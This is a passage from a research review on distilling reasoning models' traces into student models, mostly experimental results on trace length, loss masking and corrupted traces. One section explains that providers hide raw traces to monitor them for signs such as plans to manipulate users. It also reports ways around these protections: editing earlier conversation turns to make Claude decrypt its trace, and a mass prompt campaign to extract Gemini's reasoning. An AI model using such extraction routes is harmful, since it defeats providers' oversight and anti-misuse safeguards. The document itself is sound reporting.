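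One of Griot and colleagues' students shows the same pattern more strongly. Llama-3.1-8B, trained with LoRA, scored 59.0% overall after training on answers alone and 41.7% after training on cut-off traces. In science, the scores were 70.3% and 45.9%. But both Qwen students trained with LoRA did better with cut-off traces than with answers alone. A cut-off trace may do less damage where its opening already recalls the relevant fact, as it often would on a multiple-choice question about medicine, than where the opening only describes the situation.

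Lù and Reddy also trained a student on runs in which Gemini 3 Pro had a high thinking budget, which let it reason for longer before responding. This student completed 24.4% of the tasks, compared with 41.5% for the student trained on reduced-budget runs, and did worse than the untrained model. The higher budget did not make the visible traces longer. Lù and Reddy suggest that the teacher did more of its reasoning internally and wrote out only a summary, which gave the student less to learn from.

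Missing reasoning can't be the only problem, because the student should then have done about as well as the one trained on actions alone, which completed 33.6%. A summary that omits the decisive step might mislead a student as a cut-off trace does, but nobody has checked these traces for that. The high-budget teacher also succeeded less often, by 3 to 12 points depending on the website. But its lower success rate seems unlikely to account for a fall of 17 points, because only its successful runs entered the training set and there were nearly as many training steps as before.

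### The same text with loss on different parts

Deleting a trace changes both what the student reads during training and what it learns to write. *Beyond the Answer* separates the two by keeping the training text fixed and varying which tokens count toward the loss. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue questions, each with passages of evidence. They made the traces by having a larger model, Qwen3-14B, improve or correct the student's own attempts. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference. The last row comes from ordinary answer-only training, which used a slightly different set of questions.

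| Tokens that count toward the loss | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| Trace and answer, all tokens equal | 59.2 | 65.2 | 63.0 |
| Trace and answer, extra weight on the answer | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |
| Answer only, trace still in the text | 57.3 | 41.7 | 48.0 |
| Trace only | 40.4 | 47.8 | 44.3 |
| Answer only, trace deleted | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 |

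When the loss was computed only on the answer, the student did almost as well on MuSiQue as when it was computed on everything, but it scored below the untrained model on the two benchmarks it had not trained on. This student never practiced writing traces, and without that practice the benefit of good reasoning did not carry over to the other benchmarks.

Accuracy was poor everywhere when the loss covered only the trace. Part of the reason may be that Li and colleagues told the larger model not to state the answer in the trace, and filtered out traces that did. A student trained on such traces is given little training in stating an answer, and the benchmarks require the exact phrase.

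Giving the answer extra weight in the loss raised the score on 2WikiMultiHopQA by 3.4 points and made no clear difference on the other datasets. On MuSiQue, therefore, the long trace did not keep students from learning the answer when the loss was averaged in the ordinary way, even though the answer contributed only a small share of that loss.

The traces in these experiments are partly the student's own. Li and colleagues also tested more directly what a teacher passes on, by training students on traces that Qwen3-14B wrote from scratch, with three different methods for choosing among them. On MuSiQue, the familiar benchmark, the traces seemed to add nothing, since the students scored between 53.9% and 56.8%, compared with 56.2% from answers alone. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, which was unfamiliar, they scored between 60.0% and 63.0%, at least 12 points above the 47.9% from answers alone.

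That advantage disappeared when Li and colleagues reversed the direction, training on 2WikiMultiHopQA and testing on MuSiQue. The student trained on answers scored 48.2%, slightly above the 44.9% to 46.9% from training on the teacher's traces. The difference was more consistent on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long documents. Training on answers lowered the student's score by 9 or 10 points, depending on the training set, while training on the teacher's traces lowered it by less than 5. Training on traces may therefore protect existing skills as well as add new ones, although the QuALITY test used only 300 questions.

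### How much of a trace a student needs

In competition mathematics, training with loss on the trace alone works well. In *Distilling the Essence*, Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 base models on traces that averaged between 1,400 and 2,100 tokens, most of them written by DeepSeek-R1. The final answers were also long, averaging 275 to 504 tokens, because they included a written solution. The test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students.

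Students trained with loss on the final answer alone scored lowest, even though each answer contained a short solution. Accuracy rose substantially whenever the loss covered the trace, and also covering the answer made little difference. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overlap between trace and answer. They had GPT-5.1 check 100 examples from OpenThoughts, the largest of their datasets. In 89 of them the trace already contained everything of substance in the final answer, and in all 100 it reached the same result. A student that learns to write such a trace also learns to state the answer, which was less true of the traces in *Beyond the Answer*.

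Chen and colleagues then removed text instead of masking it, keeping only the first part of each training example, with the question, trace and answer counted as one sequence. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters trained on the first half kept about 91% of the accuracy they reached with the full text, averaged over three teacher–student pairs, five datasets and both years of the AIME, with a range of 75% to 99%. In the best-performing setup on OpenThoughts, an 8-billion-parameter student scored 33.5% on the 2024 problems with full sequences and 32.2% with the first half. Training on the second half of each sequence gave much worse results, so it matters which half is kept.

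The position of the solution may explain this. GPT-5.1 also marked where each trace first derived the correct result, which was on average between 41% and 56% of the way through the full sequence, depending on the dataset. Before that point, the traces contained false starts and corrections as well as progress, with two to five phrases such as "wait" or "double-check" per example. The rest was mostly verification and restatement.

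Two details weaken the 91% figure as evidence about ordinary distillation. First, it compares final accuracies, not improvements. A student that could already solve some problems before training would keep that ability, so the share of the improvement that survives is smaller. Second, the students learned partly from the probabilities that a Qwen3 teacher assigned to each token, not just from the text. When Chen and colleagues trained one teacher–student pair on text alone, the first half kept 74% of full accuracy on the 2024 problems and 80% on the 2025 problems, compared with 86% and 88% when the same pair also used probabilities.

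In the web-agent study, by contrast, removing roughly half of the reasoning eliminated the whole gain. The two studies differed in what followed the cut. Lù and Reddy attached the teacher's action to the shortened trace, so the student learned to go straight from unfinished reasoning to an action. Chen and colleagues' training text usually ended mid-trace, with no answer attached. Their students never saw such examples, and at test time they had up to 32,768 tokens to continue reasoning. This would explain why one cut was harmful and the other nearly harmless, though the tasks also differed. An experiment that cut the same traces with and without the answer attached would settle it.

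### Small students and long traces

The length of a trace can itself be a problem for small students. Chen and colleagues' students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters stayed close to their starting accuracy however much of each sequence they trained on. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) compared short and long solutions to the same mathematics problems and found that students with up to about 3 billion parameters usually learned more from the short ones. Larger students tended to benefit more from the long ones. For the small students, a mixture worked better than either kind alone.

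The smallest student in *Compress-Distill* does not fit this pattern. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 59.6% in mathematics after LoRA training on raw traces and 51.3% after training on Llama's compressed versions. But the two studies made their short traces differently. In the 2025 study, the short and long traces came from different models, so the short ones were complete solutions in their model's normal style. The short traces in *Compress-Distill* were summaries of long ones, and a summary may skip steps that a weak student needs.

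Their two teachers also allow a comparison of naturally longer and shorter traces, and here the weaker students did score higher with the shorter ones. When trained on raw traces with LoRA, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 70.4% in mathematics with gpt-oss-120B as its teacher, 11 points more than with the wordier Qwen teacher. The same switch raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 23 points, from 45.8% to 69.0%. For Qwen3.5-9B the difference was only about one point. The teachers differ in more than trace length, so this is at best suggestive evidence that shorter traces help weaker students.

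Llama did better in mathematics after training on the Qwen teacher's compressed traces, at 58.1%, than on its raw traces, at least partly because training on the raw traces left it with more unfinished responses, which get no credit. It reached the 8,192-token limit on 15% of its responses after that training, and Griot and colleagues found that this happened mostly on long mathematical working. With gpt-oss-120B's shorter traces, Llama hit the limit much less often, and raw traces again gave better results than compressed ones.

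The closing table lists these results as percentages. For Griot and colleagues, it uses the LoRA runs with the Qwen teacher, and "short" means traces compressed by Llama. The traces in the web-agent and MuSiQue experiments were short to begin with. A dash means the study has no matching student.

| Task | Student size (parameters) | Answer only | Short trace | Long trace | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
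| Mathematics | 0.8 billion | 7.5 | 51.3 | 59.6 | Griot and colleagues |
| Mathematics | 8 billion (Llama) | 13.1 | 58.1 | 45.8 | Griot and colleagues |
| Mathematics | 9 billion | 31.9 | 90.4 | 94.3 | Griot and colleagues |
| Science | 9 billion | 91.1 | 92.8 | 94.5 | Griot and colleagues |
| Medicine | 9 billion | 65.3 | 71.5 | 75.5 | Griot and colleagues |
| Operating websites | 9 billion | 33.6 | 41.5 | — | Lù and Reddy |
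| MuSiQue, after training on MuSiQue | 8 billion | 56.2 | 53.9 to 56.8 | — | Li and colleagues |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, after training on MuSiQue | 8 billion | 47.9 | 60.0 to 63.0 | — | Li and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Up to about 3 billion | — | Usually higher | Usually lower | *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* |

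## The same answers with different traces

Training two students on the same questions and answers but different traces avoids most of the side effects of deleting the traces, because both students still learn to reason before answering. If one student then scores higher or works differently, the traces must be the cause.

The gap can be misleading, though, without a third student trained on answers alone. If one set of traces leads to a score of 60% and another to 40%, the better traces may have raised the score by 20 points, or the worse ones may have lowered it by 20.

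### Five training sets in TraceForge

The largest gap of this kind comes from *TraceForge*, which independent researcher Yan Wang released in October 2026. Wang fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 5,000 examples from a public collection of coding sessions by Anthropic's model Fable 5. Each example is one turn of a session, so the "final answer" is the coding agent's reply in that turn. The five training sets used the same prompts but differed in where the traces and answers came from. The table gives end-of-training scores on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short programming problems, as the percentage of problems solved.

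| Answers written by | Traces written by | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | 64.63 | 52.38 |
| Fable 5 | Wang's generator | 68.29 | 59.52 |
| GPT-6.1-SOL | Wang's generator | 59.15 | 60.05 |
| GPT-6.1-SOL | TraceInversion | 3.66 | 6.61 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 46.95 | 24.60 |

Wang's generator is a Qwen model that takes a question and an answer and writes a trace leading from the question to the answer. Wang trained it to imitate the traces of Qwen3.8-Max, a large model from the student's family. To make the imitations more convincing, Wang also used a second model that tries to tell them from real traces. TraceInversion is an earlier method for writing a trace to fit a known answer.

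Two students were trained on the same answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1-SOL but with different reasoning traces. One solved about 60% of the problems and the other about 5%. GPT-6.1-SOL wrote neither set of traces, so this gap can't show that a teacher's behavior passes through its own traces.

Wang suspects that a student learns more easily from reasoning in a familiar style, which would mean the gap depends on how closely the traces match the student's own style. But Wang also reports that the TraceInversion traces often restated the answer instead of deriving it, so they probably contained less reasoning as well as being in an unfamiliar style. The size of the gap also depends heavily on when Wang measured it.

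| Training step | HumanEval+, Wang's generator | HumanEval+, TraceInversion | MBPP+, Wang's generator | MBPP+, TraceInversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.61 | 7.93 | 10.32 | 35.19 |
| 600 | 13.41 | 10.98 | 30.42 | 24.60 |
| 900 | 42.07 | 21.95 | 49.47 | 42.59 |
| 1,200 | 48.17 | 17.68 | 57.94 | 28.57 |
| 1,600 | 59.15 | 3.66 | 60.05 | 6.61 |

The TraceInversion student was ahead on both benchmarks after 300 steps and only 7 points behind on MBPP+ after 900. Its scores then fell as its outputs increasingly got stuck in loops, repeating sentences or rederiving the same result. Most of the final gap on MBPP+ therefore reflects one student breaking down late in training. Wang ran each training set only once, so we don't know whether a second run would have broken down too. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, found that students sometimes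 learned more from TraceInversion's traces than from the teacher's real ones.

The last training set is also evidence that a familiar style does not fully explain the results. Qwen3.8-Max wrote in exactly the style that Wang's generator imitates, yet the student trained on its output did much worse than either student trained on the generator's output, and it also looped. The answers in this set were different too, so the student may have done worse because they were weaker, as Wang believes.

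Only the two sets with Fable 5's answers compare the teacher's own traces with substitutes. The substitutes finished ahead, but on HumanEval+ by only six problems out of 164. The teacher's traces had been 10 points ahead there at step 600 and 34 behind at step 1,200. It is unclear whether the public collection contains Fable 5's full reasoning. Wang treats the traces as real, but also writes that no provider gives out real traces. If the collection holds summaries, the comparison is between those summaries and the substitutes' full reasoning. The paper promotes a data service that supplies generated traces, so its author has an interest in the result.

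All five training sets led to nearly the same scores on three general-knowledge tests, which the students took without reasoning first. This may be because the training data was about code, or because differences between traces matter mainly when the student writes its own trace.

### Branching in R1's traces and in its students' traces

A comparison from April 2026 is better evidence of what passes from a teacher, because real teachers wrote both sets of traces. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Zhaoyi Li and colleagues collected solutions to the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems from two models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1. They kept only traces that reached the correct answer, then trained four students on each set for about the same number of steps. The table shows the students' average accuracy,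 in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | R1 traces | gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |

Every student did better with the gpt-oss traces. The gap remained after longer training, and also when three of the students had 96,000 tokens to finish a response instead of 32,000.

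To find the cause, the researchers split traces into steps of roughly a sentence each and had another model label what each step did. A step could propose a new idea, deduce something from the step before, verify earlier work, or backtrack from a dead end. Human labels matched the model's on 92.5% of 200 sampled steps. On a sample of 100 problems, R1 used 25,978 steps and gpt-oss used 11,316. Proposals made up 33.3% of R1's steps and 22.5% of gpt-oss's. R1 often moved on from an idea without working it out. It followed one proposal directly with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss.

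Its students do this too. On problems from the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-8B trained on R1's traces was 12 points more likely to follow a proposal with another proposal than the same model trained on gpt-oss's traces. In one example, about a parabola rotated by 60 degrees, the student makes four guesses in a row, most beginning with "perhaps", before calculating anything. These problems were new to the student, so it was applying a learned habit, not reciting text. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a student's vocabulary also resembled R1's.

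To test whether the habit lowers scores, the researchers removed the traces that branched most. They measured branching by the share of steps containing words such as "perhaps", "another" or "alternatively". Qwen3-8B scored 59.1% on the 2025 AIME after training on the half of R1's traces with the least branching, 5.1 points more than after training on all of them. Its average over the five benchmarks rose by 2.2 points. Training on the half with the most branching lowered the average by 1.2 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, removing the 10% of traces that branched most raised the average by 3.6 points with a response limit of 96,000 tokens, and by 1.8 points with a limit of 32,000.

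Length alone doesn't seem to explain these gains, because dropping the longest fifth of the traces lowered Qwen3-8B's average by 2.9 points. That control is imperfect, since the longest traces presumably belong to the hardest problems, which may be the most useful for training. Filtering closed less than half of the 5.3-point gap between Qwen3-8B's averages under the two teachers. Branching probably accounts for part of R1's disadvantage, but the two sets of traces also differ in some other way.

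The fit between trace and student clearly matters here, since the same two sets of traces produced a gap of about 5 points in each Qwen student and 21 in Llama. R1's traces gave worse results even though students could predict them better, with training loss settling at 0.2 to 0.3, compared with about 0.6 on gpt-oss's. These results do not support the idea that students learn most from the text they find easiest. Average loss is a crude measure of fit, though, because R1's traces contain more routine tokens that any student can predict.

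### Random digits and shuffled steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) altered one teacher's traces in controlled ways, whereas comparing two teachers changes everything about the traces at once. They took 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different versions of them. The final answer in this data is a written solution with a step-by-step explanation. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on four mathematics benchmarks.

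| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 56.7 |
| Original correct traces | 66.3 |
| Different traces, all reaching wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, written solution kept | 49.5 |
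| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters but the content of its individual steps has little effect. Changing the structure did do more harm than changing the content. The student trained on shuffled steps did no better than before training, although its responses were at least as long and contained plenty of reasoning words. It had learned to imitate the wording of steps from the middle of a trace without learning their purpose. Over 92% of its responses opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

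The claim about content needs qualifying. Training on correct traces raised the average by 9.6 points, so a student that ends 3.2 points lower has lost a third of the improvement. That student was trained on traces with wrong answers, so the comparison doesn't hold the answers fixed. Some of these differences may also be noise, since removing half of the reasoning words lowered the score by 0.4 points, while removing only a fifth of them lowered it by 4.

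Replacing 70% of the digits with random ones from 0 to 9 does less damage than it sounds, because the right digit still appears 37% of the time. The other 30% of digits are untouched, and a tenth of the replacements are right by luck. Each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time, so a student that learns these frequencies will still give the right digit the highest probability. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and accuracy falls to 2.7%. The student can apparently filter out scattered errors, but it still needs correct arithmetic to learn from.

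"Structure" here also covers more than style. A proof with its steps in random order is no longer a proof, and steps taken from other problems are irrelevant to the question, even if each is sound. These changes destroyed the connection between steps, which most people would count as part of the content.

The student trained with all steps deleted is in effect an answer-only student, so this study also measures extra transfer. Training on traces and solutions together gave 16.8 points more than training on written solutions alone. Part of that gap probably arises because the student trained on solutions alone writes shorter responses at test time, as in the experiments that removed traces.

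### Wrong traces on questions that need no trace

Two more studies used traces whose correctness a program can check. No teacher model wrote these traces, so the results concern what students learn from traces in general.

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) built two-step traces for questions about a given text. One question is where a man worked during his time at Haigazian University. The correct trace identifies the time relation as "during" and quotes the line about his job at the History Museum of Armenia. The incorrect trace names another relation and quotes a line about another employer. Both end with the correct answer, the museum. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each student, including one trained on answers alone.

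| Questions | Student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA (events in time) | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO (web searches) | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| bAbI (simple stories) | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |
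| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |

Students trained on incorrect traces beat those trained on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons, so a correct trace doesn't guarantee a better student. But in five of the seven, the student trained on answers alone beat the one trained on correct traces. These students could mostly find the answer in the text without writing anything first. When correct traces contribute little, replacing them with incorrect ones loses little. On MARCO, the one dataset where correct traces did best, incorrect traces lowered both students' scores by 5 or 6 points.

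Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, show the same thing more clearly, because they could control how hard the problems were. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems with up to 15 arithmetic operations and also tested them on longer ones. Some models trained on "swapped" traces, where each problem was paired with the trace from a different problem. Others trained on traces in which the words of the opening sentences were scrambled together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

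| Training traces | 1 to 15 operations | 15 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 17.7 |

The model trained on swapped traces answered 82% of ordinary problems correctly, even though the traces it wrote were about something else. Most of these problems were short enough to solve without any working, and the model trained with no traces scored 88%, so the swapped traces did slight harm. The content of the traces did matter on problems with 15 operations, which were too long to solve without working. On those, the score fell from 99% with valid traces to 20% with swapped ones.

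Scrambling the openings of the training traces gave a different result. None of the models trained this way wrote traces that passed the checker, but a model trained on traces with the first tenth of their sentences scrambled did as well as one trained on valid traces. The rest of each training trace was intact and contained most of the calculation, so a trace can be invalid as a whole and still include the working a student needs.

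Even the model trained only on valid traces sometimes reached correct answers through invalid ones. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of its correct answers came from invalid traces. This is partly because the problems are artificial, with many zeros and all numbers between 0 and 22. In nearly half of these invalid traces, the model used the wrong quantity, but that quantity happened to have the right value or was later multiplied by zero.

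### Form and content

Students readily copy the form of reasoning, including unhelpful features such as R1's strings of untested ideas, second thoughts at the start of a response and blocks of scrambled words. A student trained on traces can sound like its teacher without acquiring much of its skill, as earlier imitators of ChatGPT did. The traces don't have to be entirely correct, because students tolerate scattered errors and can ignore a wrong trace when the question is easy. For problems too long to solve without intermediate steps, students need traces whose steps mostly follow from one another and concern the problem.

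The form of a reasoning trace can also affect how much skill a student gains from it. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) propose that a company could protect its model by changing the style of its reasoning whenever it suspects that a customer is collecting training data. They altered the internal activations of Google's Gemma-3-12B to make it reason in one of four styles: writing in dense jargon, thinking aloud informally, digressing into an irrelevant problem, or first pursuing a wrong approach. Its answers mostly stayed correct, but students from several model families learned less from the altered responses. Two of the four styles add irrelevant or mistaken reasoning, so style alone may not explain why the students learned less.

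## Students trained when the teacher's trace is hidden

Most of the experiments so far needed a teacher whose traces the researchers could read. Anyone can run an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's and save everything it writes, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not show customers the raw traces of their reasoning models. A developer who wants to distill one of those models has its final answers and, at most, a summary of its reasoning.

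### What the providers show, and why

OpenAI has hidden traces since September 2024, when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that OpenAI wanted to check traces for signs of trouble, such as a plan to manipulate the user. That only works if the model can think freely, so OpenAI did not train the traces to follow its policies and did not want users to see them. The post also cites user experience and competitive advantage. According to its current developer guide, OpenAI still provides only summaries of traces, and only on request. The guide also describes safeguards against distillation, such as removing earlier reasoning when a customer moves a conversation to a less capable model.

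Anthropic's rules are similar. Its *Thinking* documentation says that on Claude 5 and later models, developers get no reasoning text unless they ask for it, and then they get a summary written by a different model. Customers also receive the full trace in encrypted form, which they can send back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a customer could get Claude to decrypt and print the trace by editing the part of the conversation that came before it. For new accounts on several recent models, and for all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic now rejects such edits unless the customer agrees to drop the trace.

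Anthropic says it worries that unauthorized distillation on an industrial scale could give a student model Claude's capabilities without its safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks. It cites no experiment showing that students fail to learn the safeguards, and the models that imitated ChatGPT in 2023 learned some of its refusals from final answers alone.

Google's *Gemini thinking* documentation describes the same default, in which Gemini returns only the final output and summaries are optional. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, apparently to copy its abilities in languages other than English. Google says that it wants to protect its proprietary logic and training data, and that some of its defenses can make a student trained on Gemini's output perform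 worse.

Because of these policies, text labeled as a teacher's trace in published experiments may be a summary. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning of some models, including Fable 5, so the public coding sessions used in *TraceForge* probably contain summaries of Fable 5's reasoning, unless someone extracted the originals. Lù and Reddy suspected that Gemini 3 Pro's high-budget traces were also summaries.

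### Better answers without traces

If the student is itself a reasoning model, training it on answers alone can stop it from reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, from May 2026, tested this on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The training data came from an existing set of chemistry questions, each with an explanation followed by the answer but no separate trace. The researchers counted a response as having valid reasoning if it contained a complete, non-empty trace that a program could separate from the answer, even if the trace was incorrect.

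Reasoning models normally write the trace between an opening and a closing tag. A developer whose data has no traces can either leave the tags out or include them with nothing in between. For each format, the table gives the percentage of responses with valid reasoning at the end of training, on new chemistry questions and on grade-school math problems, which were not in the training data.

| Student | Chemistry, empty block | Chemistry, no block | Math, empty block | Math, no block |
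|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0 | 60 | Above 60 |
| Nemotron-7B | 0 | 0 | About 100 | About 100 |
| Llama-R1-8B | 71 | 0 | 100 | 58 |
| Olmo-3-7B | About 60 | About 60 | 80 | 45 |

Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped producing valid traces on chemistry questions altogether, while their accuracy on those questions kept rising, to between 50% and 57%.

Neither including an empty block nor omitting it was reliably safer. Llama-R1-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, kept most of its traces with an empty block and lost all of them on chemistry without one. Qwen3-8B, however, did better on math without the block. For three of the four models, the default format in the model's own software was the worse choice.

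These students probably learned to do some of their reasoning in the answer itself, because their training answers began with an explanation. A rate of 0% therefore doesn't mean that they answered without any working.

The researchers then kept the empty block in the training text but left it out of the loss, so training no longer pushed the student to write one. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B now kept a high rate of valid reasoning on math and code, and much more of it on chemistry than before. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the new task was somewhat lower, peaking at 44% to 47%. Each test used only 256 questions, so differences of a few points may be noise.

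The same study trained students on reasoning that GPT-5-mini wrote for the chemistry questions, presumably on request, since OpenAI hides that model's real trace. Qwen3-8B benefited, and its chemistry accuracy peaked at 55%. Nemotron-7B peaked at 49%, below the 51% and 56% it reached with the two versions of answer-only training that left the empty block out of the loss. Olmo-3-7B was harmed most. Its rate of valid reasoning on math fell to 22%, compared with 53% and 69% after the same two versions, mainly because it left traces unfinished. Training on another model's reasoning therefore doesn't reliably preserve the student's own reasoning.

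### Whether a student reasons, and how well

A student that writes fewer traces may still reason well when it does write one. After training with empty blocks, Qwen3-8B solved 80% of the math problems overall but 98% of those where it produced valid reasoning. Since it did so on 60% of problems (see the table), it must have solved only about 53% of the rest. This gap overstates the benefit of the traces if the student tended to skip them on harder problems. But in a small check, another model judged the remaining traces correct about as often as those from before training.

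A separate experiment with Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B points to the same conclusion. Training on another model's replies to ordinary chat requests can lower a student's mathematics scores, even when the replies don't involve mathematics. When the researchers trained these two students on such replies with reasoning switched off, then switched it back on for the test, the students kept more of their mathematical ability.

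A likely explanation is that a student trained on another model's replies copies that model's way of working through a problem, which it has had little practice using. This interferes with its mathematics when it does the work in the reply. A student that works in a separate trace can keep reasoning in its own style, because the replies don't show it another way to write the trace. The experiment supports this explanation, but it did not include students trained on another model's traces, so it did not measure how much harm those traces would have done.

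This seems to conflict with trace collapse, since Qwen3-8B kept its reasoning in one experiment and lost it in the other. But the student learned different things about when to reason in the two experiments. Qwen3 has a switch for reasoning, and when it is off, the software can insert an empty reasoning block before the student starts to write. The student can then learn to answer directly in that mode without learning to skip the trace when reasoning is on. In the collapse experiment, the student was trained to write the empty block itself. Removing that block from the loss preserved much of the reasoning, which fits this explanation.

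Trace loss also depends on the subject. After training on chemistry, Qwen3-8B lost all its traces on chemistry questions but fewer than half on math. In the chat experiment, the researchers trained on general requests and tested on math, so they were testing outside the training subject, where collapse is usually mildest. A long run on one narrow task may still disable the reasoning mode, as happened to the models fine-tuned to assign medical codes. Answer-only training can easily change how often the student reasons, though it seems to leave the student's way of reasoning largely unchanged.

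### Removing the trace to protect a direct-answer student

The risk is reversed when the student normally answers directly. *ThinkSwitch* (Saini and Pandey, 2026) used two versions of Qwen3-4B, one built to think before answering and one built to answer at once. Saini and Pandey had the thinking version answer 15 competition problems from the 2025 AIME, deleted its traces, and trained the direct version on what was left. They then blended the updated direct version's weights with the thinking version's to make a new thinking version, and repeated the cycle.

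On 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, the direct version improved from 10 correct answers to 20, and the thinking version from 14 to 22. The same procedure with 15 biomedical questions raised the direct version's score from 13 to 18 and the thinking version's from 18 to 25, again out of 30. When Saini and Pandey left the traces in the training text, both versions immediately got worse and did not recover.

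With so few questions, the smaller gains could be chance. Training made only about six updates to the model per cycle, so the direct version probably learned to use mathematics it already knew rather than learning much that was new. Six updates are also too few to learn to write long traces well, so the harm from leaving them in is weak evidence about larger training sets, where traces usually helped.

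Still, the result fits trace collapse. In both cases, the damage came from training text that did not match how the student normally responds. Training on text without traces can make a reasoning student stop reasoning, though the same text suits a student that answers directly.

### Asking the teacher to explain each step

Customers who can't see a trace can still ask for an explanation. *Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, October 2026) turned this into a procedure. The teacher first gives an answer with a brief list of steps. A separate request for each step then gives the teacher the original problem and the whole brief solution, and tells it to derive that step from the problem, check it, and correct the earlier solution where necessary. The student is trained on the expanded steps, joined in order and followed by the answer. Solutions whose parts contradict one another are left out.

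The requests present the first answer as possibly wrong because a teacher asked only to justify an answer may miss what it leaves out. For example, a brief solution to √((x − 1)²) = 2 might give only x = 3. Substituting 3 into the equation shows that it works, but the teacher has to solve the equation again to find the second solution, x = −1.

Yu and colleagues compared this with two simpler requests, one to explain the answer and one to explain all the steps in a single reply. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by two students with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as teacher. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench programming contest problems.

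| Training text | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, LiveCodeBench | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 70.9 | 29.1 | 49.6 | 10.9 |
| Explanation of the answer | 72.1 | 33.7 | 53.7 | 13.0 |
| All steps explained in one reply | 75.3 | 36.9 | 55.4 | 13.8 |
| Each step explained separately | 79.3 | 40.1 | 59.9 | 18.4 |

The average gain over the untrained student was 3.5 points from explanations of the answer, 6.1 from a single explanation of all the steps, and 9.1 from separate explanations. This order held in all 16 comparisons, which covered two teachers, two students and four benchmarks. The separate explanations are presumably longer and were also checked for contradictions, so their extra gain may come partly from more text or fewer mistakes.

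It is unknown how much of the benefit of full traces this recovers, because Yu and colleagues did not train a student on the teacher's actual traces. Their students scored about one point higher on average than students trained with Trace Inversion, whose invented traces have sometimes taught students more than real ones. This is only an indirect hint that the separate explanations might teach about as well as real traces. The models and data differed between studies, and Trace Inversion did very badly in *TraceForge*.

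Adding detail to explanations eventually stopped helping students. Yu and colleagues showed students explanations of grade-school math steps, without training them further, and measured how often each student then completed the step correctly. Splitting the steps once more and explaining the smaller parts made almost no difference.

These explanations all count as final answers because the teacher wrote them for the customer to read, but to the student they are much the same as short traces. The short trace in the example of the odd divisors of 60 could appear word for word as an answer. Providers also put some of the reasoning into answers on purpose. When OpenAI hid o1's traces, it said it was teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from them in its answers.

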